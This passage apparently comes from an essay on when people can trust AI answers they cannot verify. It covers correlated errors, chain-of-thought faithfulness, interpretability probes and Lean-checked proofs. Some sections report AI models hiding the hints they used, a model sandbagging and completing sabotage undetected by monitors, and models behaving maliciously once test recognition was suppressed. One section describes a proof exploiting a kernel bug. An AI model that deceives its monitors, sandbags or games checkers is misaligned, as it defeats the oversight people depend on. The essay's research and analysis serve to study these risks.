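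Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

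Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options, and they give the same answer to a new question. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, they are both right 81% of the time and agree on a wrong answer only 0.33% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓), so confidence in the shared answer should be 99.6%. Suppose instead that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that they then choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They are both right 85% of the time and agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time, so confidence should be 0.85/0.88, or 96.6%, and the chance of an error is about eight times as large as in the independent case.

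Agreement still raises her confidence from 90% to 96.6%. But that figure depends on how often the models make the same mistake, which people can measure only on questions whose answers they can check. On unverifiable questions, they can count only how often the models agree.

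## What looking inside a model can establish

Researchers can examine how a model reached an answer even when nobody can check the answer. They can read the reasoning it wrote, trace the computation in the network, or train a probe, a small classifier that estimates a property such as truth from the network's internal activity. Doing this for the predictor's unverifiable answer would give them information they couldn't get by scoring more questions. But that information would be a reason to believe the answer only if it accurately describes what happened in the network, and what happened there makes a right answer more likely.

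### Hints that models don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

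Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation in several steps that ended in 4 and included some invented arithmetic. An analysis of the network showed that these steps had contributed little to the answer.

An omission like this matters a lot when nobody can check the answer. Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a model and mentions that she suspects lupus. The model outputs "lupus" with a page of reasoning about the symptoms alone. If her remark caused the answer, the model has only repeated her guess, and she shouldn't become more confident in it.

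Written reasoning can also make a right answer look wrong. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. A reader who rejected the final answer because of the 16 would be mistaken.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can leave out a hint and still be accurate about what it includes. A network does many things in parallel, and no short text could list them all. They tested three small models and found that at least 80% of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that was unfaithful by the usual standard. But some of the answers changed when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, so the text had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

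The models also answered the same questions repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its answers would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Someone with a single answer from such a model would usually see no mention of the hint, though she could ask the same question several more times. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option.

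### When a model has to write its reasoning down

A model can copy "the answer is A" without mentioning it. But if using a hint takes more computation than the network can do before it produces its next word, the model has to write out intermediate steps. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests whether these steps reveal that the model used the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a hint about the answer to each one. The answers were whole numbers, so the model was unlikely to guess them. Some of the 131 hints were simple, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002.

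METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't decode the clue without writing. It found only three in which the text plausibly contained neither the decoding steps nor any mention of a clue. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, since a text that attributed the numbers to a dream would pass as long as it contained the calculation.

METR then gave another model, o3, the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and had it classify whether the answer came from a clue. It caught 99.3% of the answers that did and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Suppose that one answer in ten comes from a clue. After a flag, the probability that this answer did rises from 10% to 74%, and if there is no flag it falls to about 0.08%. So a detector can find a text very informative even if the text never admits to using a clue. (METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use clues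 reliably, which may have made them mention clues more often too.)

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) found a similar pattern in eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With simple hints, models often chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. Depending on the model, they did this 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option without any hint. With hints that took several steps to decode, this gap nearly disappeared for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it almost always disclosed them. Dhoot and colleagues couldn't tell whether the other models had failed to decode the harder hints or had decoded them and chosen a different option.

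Similarly, *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged a correct hint more than 80% of the time when it was an equation, but often less than 10% of the time when it was just the answer.

Questions that nobody can check are often hard, so a model will probably need to write a lot to answer them, which makes its written reasoning more useful. How much it needs to write depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues found that writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at decoding hints based on long multiplication by 44 to 56 percentage points, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models improve, they can presumably do more without writing it down. The models in this study also often mentioned hints they could have used silently, but nobody had trained or told them not to.

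Readers must also be able to judge what they read. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a panel of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security and the reference answer. The panel classified each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Of 34 analyses that human reviewers had judged incorrect, the panel classified only four as incorrect. One of the others claimed that a certain character in the input would make a program write past the end of its memory. The program stops reading at that character, so the claimed attack can't work, but the panel unanimously accepted the analysis.

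### The reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and warned that its reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

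When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage undetected. The first result is more worrying for someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because a deliberately wrong answer could come with reasoning that looks innocent. But these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, so we can't infer from them how often Astra's reasoning misleads an ordinary user. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

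Astra's reported design makes this limit less reliable. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses "looped Transformers", which run their internal state through the same layers repeatedly. Such a network can do more computation before it writes a word, so Astra might be able to use a clue without writing out its steps, even where another model would have to. The experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

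A user can't easily look up how faithful a given model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness differently. METR's figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and a Qwen model, so they are not good evidence about Astra.

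### How a model adds 36 and 59

Circuit tracing examines a model's computation rather than the text it produces. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for parts of the network. The substitute approximates the original's calculations using "features", units that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 6. For a given question, researchers calculate how much each feature contributed to other features and to the answer, and graph these contributions. They then test the graph by suppressing or activating features in the original network and checking whether its output changes as they would expect from the graph.

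Anthropic's researchers used this method to find the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One estimates the total, starting from features for "near 36" and "near 60" and arriving at about 92. The other finds the last digit, using something like a lookup table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model's explanation, that it carries the 1, describes none of this. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

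If this account is complete, it can help us judge which sums to believe. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the model should get it right even when the numbers are long. The whole answer will be right only if the rough estimate falls within 5 of the true total. If the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by exactly 10. Someone who knew only that the model gets 99% of sums right would have no reason to expect its errors to be multiples of 10.

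The same researchers found a mechanism that bears on whether to believe what the model says about people. By default, features that stand for "can't answer" are active, and features for familiar names suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball", but asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport anyway. The model can also give a false answer without any interference, if it has features for a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. A user therefore has reason to be suspicious of an obscure claim about a famous person, even when the model states it fluently.

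Researchers can also use tracing to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw it compute the square root of 64, as its text described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its text described a calculation, but they found no sign of one in the network.

These are still isolated examples. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute might also reach the same outputs as the original by different means, so they need the experiments on the original network. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method another way, by applying it to a mechanism that researchers had already worked out.

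### Words a model is disposed to write

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a faster way to read a network's internal activity. At each layer, a network represents its current state as a long list of numbers, h. A small change in h changes the numbers in the final layer, and so the words the model is likely to write. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects over 1,000 varied texts and averaged them into one matrix per layer, J. They then calculate

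scores for each word = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the network's own table for turning its final state into words, and "norm" and "softmax" rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring words are those that this internal state would, on average, dispose the model to write at some point, even if it never writes them. They call the method the Jacobian lens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens, although neither word was in the request or the reply. When the model read code containing a bug, the lens showed that it had detected the bug. When the model was given only a protein's sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function. A biologist given an unexplained prediction about that protein could use the lens to check whether the model had identified the protein correctly.

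The lens can also cast doubt on a track record by showing that a model has recognised a test. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations of these words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously, much as Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence. The basic lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the network. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But the researchers already knew what was wrong with that model, so we can't infer from this one success how often the lens would miss deception in a model nobody suspected.

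### Probes for truth

None of these methods directly measures whether an answer is true. A truth probe is meant to do so. To train one, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and record the network's internal activity as it processes each one. If h is this activity, the usual probe calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and the researchers adjust the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. They then measure its error rate on statements they had set aside, and finally apply it to a new statement.

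The labels come from people, so a probe trained in this way might learn to detect what people would accept instead of what is true, as one of ARC's two reporters does. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this by not using labels at all. (Burns later led OpenAI's experiments with weak teachers.) They turned each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Exactly one of them is true, so they looked for a probe that minimises

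(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it small, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to answer wrongly.

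Levinstein and Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that properties other than truth also pass this test. Most people accept one statement in each yes-or-no pair and reject the other, so a probe could satisfy the formula perfectly while detecting popular opinion. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Japan". Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed the same year that when a text included the opinion of a character called Alice, a probe trained without labels could end up detecting her opinion.

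A probe that detects popular opinion will fail on the questions that most people get wrong, and nobody can tell whether a question is one of them if its answer can't be checked.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe estimates whether a model's answer conflicts with the model's own information. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on simple examples of honest and dishonest text. They then tested the probes in unfamiliar settings, including some where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers nevertheless thought it wasn't good enough to be a robust defence.

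Even a perfect deception probe wouldn't catch honest mistakes. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it is honest and never when it is deceptive, and someone thinks there is a 5% chance it is being deceptive. She should be 85.5% confident in its answer. If a probe's result lowers her estimate of that chance to 0.1%, her confidence should rise to 89.9%, but no improvement to the probe can raise it above 90%.

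A probe's high score also doesn't show that it has found anything a reader of the text would miss. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model's reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a security flaw. The probes had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.98, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The probes were applied to internal activity recorded while the model processed its own written reasoning, so they might have detected only the words themselves.

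Li and colleagues tested whether the model used what the probe had detected by removing that component of its internal activity and letting it answer again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random component. This is some evidence that the component matters, though the margin is small. Before anyone treats a truth probe's output as a mechanism reason, the probe should likewise do better than a reader of the text, and interfering with what it detects should change the model's answer.

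### What a perfect explanation would leave open

Suppose researchers knew exactly what a network computes. Oh and Jin argue that this still wouldn't tell them how the world works. They write f for the phenomenon, h* for the model that approximates it, and g* for an explanation that approximates the model:

f ← h* ← g*.

The test of reliability compares the model h* with the outcomes of the phenomenon f, and the test of faithfulness compares g* with h*. Neither test uses the structure of f, meaning its causes and mechanisms, so high scores on both cannot establish that the model works as the phenomenon does. Three cases support this.

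In the study of COVID-19 X-rays, the networks used, among other things, the markers that show which side of the body is which. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The explanation that pointed to the markers was therefore faithful. But it presented the markers just as it presented cloudy areas of the lungs, and only someone who knew radiology could tell that the cloudy areas were a sign of disease and the markers weren't. Doctors likewise needed to know about intensive care to see what was wrong with the pneumonia model's rule about asthma.

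In the second case, the misleading feature causes no errors in testing. Suppose that in every hospital where the network can be tested, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease, so no test on these patients can distinguish the two. A single sick patient in a healthy patient's position could distinguish them, but researchers have to know to look for such a patient or to produce the image artificially.

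The third case has no misleading feature. Two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only the first computes its answers the way the phenomenon produces them. Both are reliable, and researchers could have a perfectly faithful explanation of each. A scientist who had only the second model would be wrong to think that its explanation described how nature produces the phenomenon, and she couldn't detect the mistake from the models' scores, because they would be the same.

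Researchers can build a causal structure into a model from the start, but Oh and Jin argue that they must already have evidence that the structure is right, and that the finer details of how the model carries out each step may still differ from nature's. They think a faithful explanation can still suggest hypotheses, provided that scientists test them in other ways, as the mathematicians tested their conjecture about knots.

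The argument applies only to beliefs about structure. Oh and Jin accept that a model's record alone can justify a person in believing its prediction, even if the person doesn't know why the prediction is right. The record is enough for a new patient who resembles those in the tests, but not for the sick patient in the position typical of healthy patients, because two networks with identical records disagree about him. A doctor who learned that her network detects position would have good reason not to believe its prediction for this patient, although she would need to know some medicine to see why.

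### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

An experiment with simulated planets gives a concrete example. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the paths of planets in a large number of simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravity, by which the force between two bodies is

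F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers then trained the network a little further, to output the forces. This should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law, but its forces were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got expressions that looked nothing like Newton's. The expressions also differed between samples of solar systems, although the same law of gravity should hold for all of them.

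Someone who wants to know where a planet will be next can rationally believe this network's prediction if the solar system is like those in its tests. She shouldn't believe a law of gravity that someone has extracted from the network. She also has little reason to believe its predictions about situations unlike those in the simulations, such as a star passing close to the planets. A person who knew Newton's law could still calculate what would happen in that case.

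The experiment doesn't rule out that the network contains something corresponding to Newton's law but fails to use it for a new task. The experiment also supports Oh and Jin for a reason that doesn't depend on the network's failure. The researchers could recognise a wrong law because they already knew the right one. If the formulas had described a force that nobody had studied, their strangeness alone wouldn't have shown that they were false.

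### The track record of the inspection

People often turn to a model's mechanism because its track record doesn't cover the question they care about. But methods of inspection need checking too, and researchers check them on cases where they know what to find. Goodfire checked its method on a known mechanism, researchers used the Jacobian lens to expose models deliberately trained to misbehave, and truth probes have error rates on statements with known answers. Suppose a probe has been right about 990 out of 1,000 known statements. Someone who applies it to an unverifiable statement must still decide whether a track record on checkable cases is a reason to trust the result. She could inspect the probe, but then she would need a reason to trust that inspection. So a reason based on a model's mechanism rests partly on the track record of the method used to inspect it.

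Schuster and Boge point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) that we usually have no correct answer to check an explanation of a neural network against. They instead propose two consistency tests. Different methods should give the same explanation of the same model and different explanations of different models. Each method should also give similar explanations in similar cases and distinct ones in distinct cases. Popular methods have failed these tests. For example, some maps that highlight the important parts of an image looked much the same for a trained network as for one with random weights. Passing the tests wouldn't prove an explanation right, since several methods can agree and all be wrong.

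A defender of mechanism reasons can reply that the track record of an inspection method may extend to questions that the model's own track record doesn't cover, because researchers can test a claim about a network without knowing the right answer to the question. For example, they can test whether Claude uses its table of last digits for a particular sum by suppressing the table and seeing whether the last digit changes, even if nobody has ever worked out the sum. They could do the same with an answer that nobody can check, because they can always run another experiment on the model. This helps circuit tracing much more than it helps truth probes. Researchers use a truth probe to judge whether a statement about the world is true, but such an experiment can show only that the model uses what the probe detects.

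The other argument is that a network may process very different questions in the same way, which is also the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection. There is some evidence for this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested probes on the same kind of model as Johnston and colleagues. These models are much less accurate when the prompt contains "Bob" than when it contains "Alice". The best kind of probe recovered 89% of this gap in accuracy, and 75% on questions harder than any it had trained on. However, the models hadn't learned to hide anything from a probe, and the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions too.

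Researchers could test the reply by comparing how fast the two records decline. They would train a probe on easy questions only, then measure the model's accuracy and how well the probe tells right answers from wrong ones as the questions get harder. Suppose the model's accuracy falls to 70% on the hardest questions. If the probe still labels 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones as right, as it did on the easy questions, that label should raise a person's confidence in an answer from 70% to 95%. If it still labels 90% of right answers as right but now does the same for 60% of wrong ones, the label should raise her confidence only to 78%.

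A stricter test would use questions that are still open. Researchers could record a probe's verdicts on a model's answers today, keep those verdicts from being used for training, and score them as the questions are settled. As with the two reporters, the answers that most experts now reject would be the most informative. The test could take decades, and it would leave out questions that are never settled.

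## Answers that come with their own proof or argument

Sometimes a person can judge an answer without knowing the model's record or its workings. Pierre de Fermat believed that 4,294,967,297 is prime. Suppose a model answers that it isn't, and adds that it equals 641 × 6,700,417. Anyone can do the multiplication and believe the answer, even if the model was wrong about the last thousand numbers. It also doesn't matter whether the model used these factors to reach its answer.

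Few answers are this easy to check. A proof may be too long for anyone to read, and an argument may depend on facts that only specialists know. The reader then has to rely on something else, such as a proof-checking program or a second model that looks for mistakes.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, and that a map containing any of these arrangements couldn't be the smallest. The second part took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat the work by hand.

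The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. They expect to be able to survey a proof, which means reading it through and being convinced by it. Nobody can survey this one, so people believe the theorem partly because they have evidence that the computer worked properly, much as they might believe the result of an experiment.

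Tymoczko imagines a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later Simon announces that some proofs are too long to write down but that he has checked them himself. Other Martians prove some of these results but not others, and eventually they accept anything he says because of his track record. Tymoczko thinks that an appeal to a computer has the same logical form as an appeal to Simon, although people have good grounds for thinking that computers are reliable.

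In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*, Tyler Burge (1998) argues instead that a person can be entitled to rely on a computer's result without first collecting evidence about the computer. An entitlement, in his sense, is a justification that she need not be able to state. His argument builds on his earlier Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes in his paper on experts. Under this principle, a person is entitled to accept something she understands that is presented to her as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". She has to read the computer's output, just as she has to hear a colleague's proof, but Burge thinks neither experience is part of what justifies her belief in the theorem.

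Goldman's examples show that other evidence can easily strengthen or defeat this entitlement. If a stranger states a sophisticated theorem, you have much more reason to believe him if you know he is a mathematics professor than if you can see he is nine years old. If someone describes passing cars while your eyes are closed, you lose your reason to believe him when you open them and see that he is blindfolded. Anyone who knows that language models can write fluent proofs of false statements has a similar reason to doubt a model's proof. The principle also can't settle which model to believe when two offer proofs of opposite claims, since it supports both equally. So even someone who accepts Burge's view needs to know something about where a model's proof came from, or who or what has checked it.

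### How a proof checker moves trust

A formal proof spells out every step in terms of basic axioms and rules of logic, so that a program can check it. Thomas Hales turned to this method after proving the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Referees at a leading journal spent years on his proof and couldn't certify all of it (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). The formal version then took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI models have made writing formal proofs much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had written in 11 days.

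That proof is in Lean, the proof-checking software most popular among mathematicians. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step and should reject any wrong one, even if the rest of Lean or the author of the proof is unreliable. A person who believes the theorem therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the model that wrote the proof. She has both kinds of reason to trust the kernel, because programmers can read it and know how it works, and it has a long record of checking proofs.

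The kernel can still contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. This gap made it possible to prove a contradiction, and from a contradiction one can prove anything. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report.

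The same false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of a second, independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug. If each of two kernels accepts one bad proof in 1,000 and their bugs are unrelated, only one bad proof in a million should pass both. But a model that searches for a proof both kernels accept may find that one, so multiplying the error rates can overstate how much protection a second kernel adds. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen a report of the second bug.

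By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote the proof under close human supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). This may sound circular, since the official kernel checked the proof, and the proof assumes that the relevant set theory is consistent. De Moura also warns that the software that runs con-leche could have bugs. But several different programs would now all have to accept a false theorem, and a person can reasonably consider this much less likely than a mistake in a long proof that only humans have read.

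### What the formal statement says

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but can't check whether that statement means what its readers think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as

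for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This slip is harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

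An expert can usually spot such mistakes in a short statement. But some theorems use concepts that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet define. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard says that just stating it takes about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This inference is reasonable because a random mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

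Someone must also run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claims until the company had lent him a larger one. Most people will never run such a check themselves and depend on someone like Buzzard to tell them that the code compiled and that the statement it proves is the right one.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

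On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model that the company hadn't released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Somewhat under half of the manuscripts come with Lean code.

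The manuscripts without Lean code are the weaker group. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the other two depended on that manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still mentioned only three withdrawals.

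Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code have been withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but the share with errors could be higher, because nobody has published a count of how many of the others experts have read closely, and many are hard to read. One mathematician told a colleague that he would have thrown one of the papers away if he had received it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

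The number of problems the model failed to solve also matters. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it found correct proofs for 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 apparent successes would be wrong, and only about 80% would be real. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, for the sake of open science. The list would also help readers judge the proofs of the problems reported as solved.

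A non-specialist can therefore reasonably believe that a result without Lean code is probably right, based on the model's general success and the opinion of people like Sutherland, but she has no good reason to be 99% confident in it. If she needs to rely on a particular result, she should wait until specialists in that subject have worked through the proof.

She can be more confident about the manuscripts with Lean code, provided the code proves the theorem the manuscript claims. Leech and colleagues described these manuscripts as having complete certificates of correctness, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard reported on Xena that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity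 conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's lesser results.

For someone who knows only that a paper has Lean code, there is thus about an 87% chance that the code at least states the main theorem. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theorem if it does, and 80% confident if it doesn't. Her overall confidence should be 0.87 × 0.99 + 0.13 × 0.8, or about 97%. If an expert tells her which kind of paper she has, she can use 99% or 80% instead. (Buzzard has no reason to think the remaining statements are wrong, but says nobody has tested them systematically.)

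### Believing the theorem and believing the paper

A Lean proof may justify belief in a theorem without justifying belief in the paper that comes with it. In September, OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a formal proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the two. The paper claims a stronger estimate at one point than the Lean code it cites, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, but a mathematician can't rely on it to justify using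 a step from the paper in her own work.

On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It didn't publish the 1,147-page proof, because a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced of it first. Until OpenAI publishes the proof, outsiders' only reason to believe the result is the track record of the model and the company.

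On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable proof. He considered even the machine-written draft, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, unreadable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which he admitted that his own account of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense".

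A day later, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several kernels, including con-leche, on an exported copy of the proof so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. The code depends directly only on Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked, so this statement is much easier to verify than the one about finite simple groups.

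A non-specialist can rationally be very confident that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, even though nobody has surveyed the proof and its author doesn't fully understand it. Tymoczko would say that the non-specialist's belief rests on evidence about machines and the people who ran them. That seems correct, but this evidence is much better than what the Martians had about Simon. She gains almost no understanding of why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians will have to look for that themselves.

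### Following an argument and judging a performance

Lean can't check most claims in medicine, history or economics, because people support them with evidence that makes them likely, not with proofs from axioms. Goldman's paper on experts distinguishes two ways to evaluate an argument for such a claim.

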